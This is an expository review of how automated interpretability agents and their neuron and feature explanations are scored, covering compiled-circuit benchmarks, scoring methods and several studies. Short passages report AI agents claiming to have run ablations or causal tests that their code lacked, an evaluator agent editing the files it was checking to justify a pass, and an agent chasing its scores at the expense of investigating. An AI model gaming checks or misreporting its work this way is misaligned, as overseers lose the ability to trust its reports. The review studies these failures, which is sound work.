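FIND and the synthetic neurons test only what an agent can learn from inputs and outputs. To test what an agent can learn from a network's internals, researchers can turn a program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3. A component in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

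A compiler called Tracr converts the program into a network's weights. These weights look nothing like those of a trained network, so a benchmark called InterpBench uses networks retrained so that each component keeps its role, with a penalty if components outside the circuit contribute to the answer. Khan and colleagues took 84 of these networks and wrote a correct description for each of their 163 circuit components. They also gave each component one of five general roles, such as "indicator" for the component that marks each "x".

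The HYVE agent chose the correct role for between 67% and 79% of components, depending on which language model it used. Always choosing the most common role would have been correct for 44%. Describing what a component does in its circuit was harder, and HYVE scored 0.59 out of 1 with the best model. The models differed most in working out the whole circuit's task. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83% of the tasks right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 75% and GPT-5.4 got 63%.

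Khan and colleagues then tried the same agent on ten components of an ordinary trained model, Llama-3-8B, that are involved in adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six, but Gemini, the best at identifying tasks in the benchmark, described only one correctly. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's output was related to the answer. The Llama circuit has redundant components and others that look important but have little effect, while the penalty in the benchmark networks discourages both. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the results do show that a high score on compiled circuits may not carry over to a trained network.

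### From known answers to trained networks

An agent's failures on known-answer tests probably predict its performance on trained networks better than its successes do. An agent that misses a clear exception to a simple rule is unlikely to find a less distinct one in a network with millions of units. But an agent can pass these tests and still fail on a trained network, and Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient.

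Each entity function and synthetic neuron in these tests was built from a written phrase, so a short, correct label is certain to exist. A unit in a trained network may have no such label. MAIA's designers could not build synthetic neurons that detect edges, or the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres, because their detector can't find such patterns from a phrase. A good score on the 85 synthetic neurons is therefore little evidence that an agent can explain units that respond to low-level patterns.

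The tests also rarely include units for which the right answer is "no simple description". An agent that always gives a simple description loses no points on FIND, but on a real network it would confidently label units that have no such description. Adding some functions with no simple pattern would be an easy way to measure this problem.

Many real features are also graded. A synthetic neuron for stripes mostly responds to whether the detector finds stripes, while a real unit might respond in proportion to their width or angle. FIND's numeric functions test graded behaviour, and GPT-4's code passed on only a third of them, even with a lenient threshold.

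An agent can predict a system's behaviour very well and still be wrong about how the system works. Of the 230 sets of equations that passed the tests in *Unsatz*, 25 had a different number of hidden variables from the true system. Such errors matter a lot when explaining a circuit, because the explanation has to describe its internal steps, but they matter little when describing what activates a neuron.

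A compromise is to train a network in the ordinary way but plant something in it for the agent to find. SAIA's designers built 130 test models with known dependencies, and other researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models. These models are closer to real networks, but the correct explanation of their behaviour is less certain. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. A network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass may learn to rely on the grass, the cow or both. Before marking an agent wrong for missing the grass, researchers need to change the grass in the photographs and confirm that the network's prediction depends on it.

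## Scoring an explanation when the true function is unknown

When the true function is unknown, researchers can still test whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour. If a label for a unit is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to tell which inputs will activate the unit. The test inputs need to be new, since a label can fit the examples it came from and fail on others.

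Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all published scores compare two lists of numbers. One list contains the unit's activations on a set of inputs, and the other records how well the label fits each input. The scores differ in where the inputs come from, who or what judges the fit, and how they compare the lists.

### Simulation

OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 scored labels by *simulation*, in which a language model uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. In the usual version it chooses a number from 0 to 10, and the researchers average those numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all the tokens $t$ in the test passages:

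$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Predictions that are all half the real value still score 1. SAGE's "predictive accuracy" is the same measure, calculated on held-out passages with high, medium and low activations.

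Predicting a number for every token is expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulation costs \$3,600 or more per 100,000 features, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 texts per feature. OpenAI kept the cost down by testing each neuron on only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Later audits found that this choice hid many errors.

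### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so a label mostly predicts whether the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues therefore use the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In *detection*, a judge model reads the label and five texts and decides whether each text fits the label. In *fuzzing*, the judge reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Both cost less than \$700 per 100,000 features with the same Llama model.

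A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to active and inactive texts:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{inactive})\right]$$

Guessing gives 0.5. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for real labels and 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

The same label can score high on one test and low on another. One feature's label, which described verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the judge could see that a marked "is" fitted the description. It scored only 0.43 on detection because nearly any English text contains a linking verb. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which also required the model to predict which part of the address would activate the feature.

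When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two scores that need less compute correlated much less with the ratings. One measures how much the label helps a language model predict the text (0.34), and the other uses the label as a search query and checks whether it finds the activating texts (0.32).

### Generating inputs from the label

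Another approach is to make new inputs from the explanation and measure the unit's response. For SAGE's "generative accuracy", a language model given only the explanation writes sentences that should activate the feature. Han and colleagues score the explanation by the share of these sentences whose highest activation is more than half of the highest activation among the feature's top ten exemplars.

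The MAIA evaluation also includes inputs that should not activate the unit. For each unit, a fresh copy of GPT-4 receives three labels, one each from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert. For each label, it writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images, such as a field of flowers. Another copy then picks from all 42 prompts the seven that best fit each label and the seven that fit it least. The score compares the unit's average activations on images generated from the two groups of prompts.

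The neutral images are therefore the ones least like the label. This makes them easy to tell apart from the positive images, which can hide a serious mistake.

### Buses, cars and flowers

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.0 on every picture of a bus, 4.5 on every picture of a car and 0 on everything else. An agent labels it "buses". A test on seven pictures of buses and seven of flowers gives average activations of 5.0 and 0, and a correlation of 1 between the label and the activations.

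The same label for the same neuron scores lower if seven pictures of cars are added. The label predicts no response to them, but the neuron responds strongly, so the average for pictures without a bus rises to 2.25. The difference between the groups falls from 5.0 to 2.75, and the correlation falls to 0.58.

A label can also be too broad. "Vehicles" would pass all the tests so far, because every vehicle in the pictures is a bus or a car. Seven pictures of bicycles would expose the problem. With seven pictures of each kind, 28 in total, the results are:

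| Label | False positives | Missed cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buses" | 0 | 7 (cars) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "vehicles" | 7 (bicycles) | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "buses and cars" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A *false positive* is an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, and a *missed case* is an input that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

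False positives and missed cases require different searches. To find false positives, an agent can generate many varied examples of the label and check whether they activate the neuron. Generating more buses will never show that the label "buses" is too narrow for a neuron that also responds to cars. To find missed cases, the agent has to think of testing cars itself, or search a large dataset for anything that activates the neuron and check whether the label covers it.

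### The audit of GPT-4's neuron labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports searches for false positives and missed cases in the labels GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons in 2023. The researchers randomly selected 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To find missed cases, they searched a large body of text for words that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them.

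These labels were among the best GPT-4 had written, but their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50, so they missed about half of the activating cases. A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero.

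The F1 scores had almost no relation to the simulation scores (a correlation of −0.1). Part of the reason may be that all 300 neurons had similar, high simulation scores. But the researchers also show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label says "2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong, but the mistake affects the score only if a test passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

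$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The researchers also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the output. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons encode the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept worked far better.

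The labels did better than random choice only for numbers. No single neuron changed the answer on any task, though large groups did, so some of the failure may come from studying neurons one at a time rather than from bad labels. The audit covers one early method and is weak evidence of how accurate current agents are, but its two searches are still a good way to check a label.

### Intervention scoring

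Paulo and colleagues designed a score for explanations of what a feature does to the output:

1. The target network continues a set of prompts normally.
2. It continues the same prompts while the researchers strengthen the feature.
3. A judge model reads each continuation, and the researchers measure how probable it finds the explanation.

Write $z$ for the explanation, $t$ for the normal text and $t'$ for the text with the feature strengthened. The score is the average increase in log probability:

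$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid t') - \log p(z \mid t)\right]$$

A very strong intervention can make a network repeat one word, which is easy to explain but not very informative. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. The researchers measure strength by how much the intervention changes the network's probabilities for the next token.

Intervention scoring can identify a good explanation where the other scores fail. One feature in Gemma-2-9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. In general, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. As with any steering result, a high intervention score doesn't show that the network normally uses the feature this way.

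### Testing the scores themselves

A sound score should fall when someone makes a correct label worse. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by altering the record of which inputs fit a correct label. In one test, they removed half of the fitting inputs at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of inputs recorded as fitting by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad.

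Only correlation, F1 and three related measures passed both tests. Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but it did not reliably detect labels that were too broad when half of the inputs were chosen because they produced the strongest activations, as in OpenAI's study. The difference in average activation, which is close to what MAIA's designers use, often failed to detect labels that were too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that scores based only on generated inputs are biased towards narrow labels, because inputs generated from a label can't include what the label leaves out.

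These failures happen mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose the test set for the bus neuron has seven buses, seven cars and 993 flowers. The flowers dilute the cars' effect on the average, so the difference in average activation is 4.97, almost the perfect 5.0. Correlation falls to 0.74, and F1 is 0.67 however many flowers there are.

Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a purely random sample isn't practical. Researchers can instead sample activating texts from the whole range of activations, which helps reveal cases the explanation misses. To find false positives, they also need *hard negatives*, which are inactive texts that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way to get them, which is to collect up to 50 texts that activate a feature with a similar direction but don't activate the feature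 under test.

The way a program prepares the test texts can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The program cut the activating texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token was usually the active one. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without reading the label or the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read both scored 0.838.

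Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. A rule that used only the number of marks depends less on the reconstruction, and it scored 0.969. There is no clear sign that the language models used either shortcut, and Chen's main test did not show that the position cue changed which features scored best. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

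Chen also found a more basic error in the current version of delphi, the scoring program that Paulo and colleagues released. For every feature, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples.

A simple control is to score each feature with a label that belongs to another feature. When Chen cut texts at random positions, one commercial model's simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The gap is good evidence that the model used the labels.

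Even a sound score for labels may not show that the features are meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs with random feature directions or random activation patterns. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. A pattern can therefore be easy to describe even if training did not discover it. Comparing published scores also requires care, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of texts and examples affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

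### Judge models and circularity

Language models often write the explanation, create the test and grade the result, and sometimes one model does all three. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the same model writes a feature's description and then uses it to predict which texts activate the feature.

Suppose a model labels the bus neuron "vehicles". Another copy of that model may apply that word mainly to cars and buses, so its predictions are right and the label scores well. A person might also include bicycles and trains, and so be misled about what the neuron responds to. Many labels are vague enough for this to happen. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks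 count.

Circularity is limited in the scores described so far because the activations come from the target network. A completely false label will usually score poorly, even if the judge rates it as plausible. Circularity is a greater risk when a judge only compares two written explanations, because its answer doesn't depend on any measurement of the network.

One remedy is to have unrelated models write and test the descriptions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions and test the other's. This should prevent a description from scoring well only because copies of the same model interpret it in a way that other models would not. The two models may still share some tendencies, since language models learn from similar text.

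Another remedy is to compare the judge with people. *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, found that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched human ones 97.3% of the time. It also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, and the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. The human comparison is more useful, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are closely related and could make the same mistakes. But a high match rate can be easy to reach if most texts don't activate the feature, because "no" is then usually right.

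### Checking a whole investigation

An agent that studies a circuit writes a plan, code, results and a report, and the report may not describe what the code did. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code contained none. Others claimed to have run causal tests but had used non-causal checks. In one circuit study, the "validation" only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with.

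Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to catch such problems. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read and run the work, and it makes three kinds of check:

| Check | What MechEvalAgent does |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Compares the plan, code, results and conclusions, and looks for effect sizes and statistical tests |
| Reproducibility | Runs the code, then repeats the study in a new session without access to the report |
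| Generalization | Tests the finding on another model or new data, and any new method on a similar task |

Hiding the report prevents the new session from copying its conclusions. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of up to 5%.

Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 projects: ten in which an agent repeated published research, ten in which an agent explored an open question, and ten by human researchers. In one repeated study, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. The agent may have remembered the published result. In another, the agent calculated its main result, a correlation of 0.66, from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

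Human researchers had similar problems. One published project lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, including a test of whether the method withstands attacks.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a project can fail a check and still have correct findings. The checks include whether every block of code runs without an error and whether any block repeats another, and agents often fixed their errors a few steps later. The generalization check, by contrast, is lenient, because one successful example is enough to pass.

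MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts identified. It also reported 51 that they had not, some of which may be false alarms because an item counted as a failure if any of three runs failed it. The experts were three of the paper's authors, with one reviewing each project. Running the code seems to matter a lot, since agreement with the experts was above 80% for the full system and about 45% for versions that could only read the code.

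Tan points out that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this. Bai and colleagues noticed that their evaluator tended to avoid negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass doubtful work. In early runs, it sometimes broke its instructions by editing the files it was checking to justify a pass, so they restricted its access to the files.

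## Explaining neurons and features in trained models

On trained networks, researchers have mostly used these scores to compare agents' labels with one-shot labels. Agents' labels usually score higher, sometimes by a wide margin, when a model generates new inputs from the labels. The differences are small when a judge model instead uses the labels to predict activations on existing text, and in one study the one-shot labels scored slightly higher.

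### MAIA on three vision networks

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* reports MAIA's labels for 100 units in each of three networks, ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. The designers sampled the units at random, taking more from later layers. MILAN, the one-shot captioning model, labelled the same units from their exemplars, and human experts used MAIA's tools to label a quarter of them.

The table gives the average activation on generated images that should activate the unit according to its label, then on neutral images.

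| Target network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |
| DINO (recalculated) | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |

The DINO row needed recalculating because three of its printed averages don't match the layer-by-layer figures in the same table. For MAIA's neutral images, the paper prints 0.54, even in the revised version of February 2025, but weighting each layer by its number of units gives −0.22. This correction raises the difference between MAIA's positive and neutral images from 1.39, hardly better than MILAN's 1.35, to 2.15.

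The experts' DINO averages, printed as 1.97 and −0.23, have the same problem. The experts' difference calculated from the layer figures is about 3.3, so MAIA's DINO labels were clearly better than MILAN's but clearly worse than the experts'. MAIA's designers describe it as often on par with experts, which fits the results for CLIP better than those for the other two networks.

Nearly all of MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes from a few later layers. The next table gives the difference between positive and neutral images, averaged over the units in each group:

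| Layers | Units | MILAN | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, last group of layers | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 |
| ResNet-152, all earlier layers tested | 70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CLIP, last group of layers | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 |
| CLIP, all earlier layers tested | 60 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 7.12 |
| DINO, all other layers tested | 75 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

In ResNet-152, the last group accounts for about 99% of the overall gain. DINO is a partial exception to the pattern because its last tested layer, layer 11, shows almost no gain. Units with large activations affect these averages more, but the designers report the same trend after converting activations to percentiles.

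The test may be unable to detect good labels in early layers. In two of ResNet-152's early groups, the experts' positive images activated the units slightly less than the neutral images did. Early units often respond to edges, colours or textures, which appear in almost any picture, so a "neutral" photograph of a red bus may contain them too.

MAIA also used a much more capable model to read its images than MILAN did, so this comparison can't show how much the experiments helped. The designers' earlier test of MAIA with and without an image generator is better evidence, since both versions used the same backbone. Compared with using exemplars alone, experimenting on new images from DALL-E 3 seems to have helped a lot for CLIP and ResNet-152, and perhaps a little for DINO.

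The designers also tested whether the labels are useful to people. Participants read a label and tried to pick which of four sets of ordinary photographs strongly activated the unit. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Target network | MILAN's labels | MAIA's labels | Experts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

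This comparison with the experts is fairer because all three columns cover the same 25 units per network. The experts did best on every network and had their largest lead on DINO, as the recalculated averages would suggest. The other three sets contained random photographs, so even a vague label could often lead to the right answer.

### SAGE and the gain in generative accuracy

For language models, the largest reported gains come from SAGE. Han and colleagues tested it on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in GPT-OSS-20b (an open model from OpenAI), Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia-style one-shot labels. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same exemplars, so the difference can't be due to a better underlying model.

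Averaged over the four layers, the scores were:

| Target network | Generative accuracy, one-shot | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one-shot | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy tests a label using new sentences written from it, and predictive accuracy tests the label's predictions on existing text. SAGE scored higher on generative accuracy in all 12 layers and on predictive accuracy in 11, with a tie in the other. Han and colleagues highlight a gain of 458%, from 0.12 to 0.67, in one layer of GPT-OSS-20b. Each layer's average covers only ten features, so one feature can move it by as much as 0.1. The consistency across layers is therefore more convincing than any one figure.

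One Gemma-2-2B feature shows where the gain in generative accuracy comes from. The one-shot label says the feature responds to mentions of thread safety in programming, especially "lock-related constructs and events". SAGE found through testing that it responds to locking commands in Python, C++ and Java code, but not to sentences such as "He turned the lock on the door." A model writing test sentences from the one-shot label might describe locks in plain English and fail to activate the feature, whereas it would write code if given SAGE's label.

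One feature in GPT-OSS-20b had the one-shot label "terrestrial, land-based contexts", but it responded mainly to the word "terrestrial" and to fragments of it such as "restrial". A sentence about a forest fits the label but would probably not activate the feature.

In both cases, SAGE replaced a topic with something narrower. This can raise generative accuracy, which doesn't detect labels that are too narrow. SAGE also had an advantage on this measure, because its loop writes texts and keeps the explanations whose texts activate the feature. Its average gain was 0.28 on generative accuracy but only 0.07 on predictive accuracy.

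### Harder features and repeated revision

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* tests agents on SAE features that are hard to interpret, whereas Han and colleagues chose their features at random. One-shot labels should have the most room for improvement on the hard features. The agents form hypotheses, test them on new sequences and revise their explanations based on the activations. Their prediction accuracy was 7.7% higher than that of existing methods.

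One feature seemed opaque to the researchers until an agent described it as active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism. The researchers argue that some features may look uninterpretable only because people and models have tried to explain them in a single step. That seems plausible for this feature, but a gain of 7.7% does not show how many other difficult features would become clear in the same way.

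For each feature, a model wrote a one-shot label. InterpAgent then used the same model to revise the label up to four times, and ranked all the versions by its seven scores. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised label ranked above the original.

| Backbone | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
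| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

These results are weaker than they look, because one original competes against as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their ranks were random, a revision would come first in

$$\frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

of cases. If the four revisions were nearly identical, they would behave like a single competitor and the figure would be closer to 50%. The rate that would occur by chance therefore lies somewhere between these values, and only Claude's result is above the whole range. With 60 features, a result of 83.3% is not reliably different from 80%. A comparison between the original and the final revision alone would be more informative.

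The same seven scores guide the revisions and determine the winner, so a revision can win without being a better label. Still, revision clearly improved some labels. For the feature that responds to informal French, all four revisions ranked above the original. The best revision had an average rank of 1.92 across the seven scores, compared with 4.07 for the original, where 1 is best.

Revision also showed that some features have no good single label. One feature's leading descriptions were "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research, and neither was clearly better. InterpAgent marked the feature as polysemantic and reported both descriptions. Reporting both may be more useful than confidently choosing one, though it would get no credit on a test that expects one answer.

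### A study in which the agent did no better

Parkhamchuk and Payne started from the faults of one-shot labels. They read the labels that Delphi, a widely used one-shot program, had written for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 of the 50 (38%) to be inadequate:

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A label that misses a feature's response to paragraph breaks |
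| Describes the input when the feature is really about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a word about applications |
| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | An 89-word list of days and times for a feature about event announcements |

They designed their agent's tools to address these problems. The agent could test hypotheses, look at weaker activations, steer the target network and save its findings. They then compared its explanations of 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and steer the network on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets of automated explanations and acted as the judge.

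| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score treats the explanation as a search query for activating texts. The agent and Delphi are effectively tied. Each won on 13 of the 27 features, and a difference of 2.2 points means little with so few features. The agent's explanations helped in some cases where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi labelled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television.

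The experts' low scores are more surprising. They had more ways to investigate than Delphi, and their explanations covered edge cases and effects on the output. For one feature, an expert listed "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confuse the judge. An expert who studies weaker activations as well as the strongest ones will find exceptions, and each exception makes the explanation harder to apply as a yes-or-no rule. But one expert's explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Confusion alone should produce a score of about 50%, so the judge probably took the explanation to mean something different. Parkhamchuk and Payne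 say the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand.

### Score chasing and features that affect the output

The agent could see its detection and fuzzing scores while it worked, and it learned to raise them at the expense of investigating. The clearest case is the run with 45 rewordings, described earlier. The researchers also encouraged this by revising the agent's instructions to improve its scores. As they did so, its explanations became more like Delphi's, and its scores ended up with a correlation of 0.81 with Delphi's. A simple script that wrote an explanation several ways and kept the highest-scoring version did better than both the agent and Delphi.

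The effect was most harmful for features that are better described by what they do to the output, which made up about 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne examined. Such a feature may be active on texts that have little in common except that a certain type of word is likely to come next. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

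The explanation about applications would help someone change the network's behaviour. But to use it on a detection test, the judge has to read a text and guess whether a word about applications was likely somewhere in it. A description of the words that usually come before is easier to apply, even if it leaves out what the feature does.

The agent had two tools for finding such features. One listed the words a feature makes more likely, and the other strengthened or weakened the feature while the network generated text. The agent rarely used them, because what it learned from them didn't raise its scores. A test such as Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring would have given the agent a reason to use them.

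### The case for a ceiling

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that there may be a limit on how well any method can score, and that both automated methods are close to it. Part of their evidence is that scores fell for features whose activations are spread over many different tokens. They measured this by *token concentration*, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its single most common token:

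| Token concentration | Features | Best | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Any competent method can describe a feature that responds almost entirely to one token. But an SAE feature may mix several patterns, or capture only part of a concept that the SAE has split between features. No short explanation would then fit all its activations, however carefully someone investigated it. On this view, better explanations would require better SAEs.

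The evidence for this is weak, as Parkhamchuk and Payne acknowledge. The script that beat both methods shows that higher scores were possible with the same features. A limit set by the features themselves also doesn't easily explain why the experts scored 14 to 16 points worse than the automated methods, since it would only stop them from scoring much better. A limit on what detection and fuzzing can reward fits the results better. If the experts' explanations were more accurate, the scores for these 27 features were no longer a good guide to quality.

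### Why SAGE gained and this agent didn't

The choice of score probably explains part of the conflict. A label that is too broad can still do well on detection if the inactive texts are ordinary passages. Few ordinary passages mention locks, for example, so the judge would have few chances to be wrong about the Gemma-2-2B locking feature. To measure generative accuracy, a model writes new sentences from the label, and every sentence about a door lock lowers the score. SAGE is good at correcting overly broad labels, and this score measures that correction directly.

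The best evidence for this explanation is that SAGE's average gain was four times as large on generative accuracy as on predictive accuracy, although the features, labels and backbone were the same. Parkhamchuk and Payne measured nothing like generative accuracy, so their agent could have made similar improvements that didn't show up in their scores.

But SAGE was also slightly ahead on predictive accuracy, so other differences between the studies probably matter too. SAGE used GPT-5, a more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5, and the studies used different features and one-shot methods. The choice of backbone model can matter a lot. MAIA was tested with two weaker models in place of GPT-4V, and one of them, Gemini 1.0 Pro, reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated.

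A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could take the three sets of explanations for the 27 features, have one model write new sentences from each explanation, and measure the activations. They would also need activating texts from the full range, so that very narrow explanations didn't automatically score highest. If the agent and the experts then did better than Delphi, the choice of score would explain most of the conflict.

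### Searching 131,072 features for a concept

Users often start with a concept and want to find the feature that represents it. InterpAgent's FeatureFinder found features for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content. These features were more active on matching prompts than on random controls. A language model screened the initial candidates, most of which were poor, and kept between 0.2% and 4% of them.

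SAEScientist-Bench, the September 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues, compares agents on this kind of search. It has 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, tax filings and reports of clinical symptoms. For each one, the agent writes its own test texts and submits one of the 131,072 features at a given layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Ten agents attempted every task three times, with as many queries as they liked. Their scores for four of the agents, and for features chosen by experts, were:

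| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| Experts' features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |

Selectivity measures how well the feature's activation separates texts about the concept from other texts, including confusable ones such as an English passage about Portuguese. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among everything else active on the right texts. If $r_f$ is the submitted feature's average position when all features are sorted by activation, and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the position of the experts' feature, then

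$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

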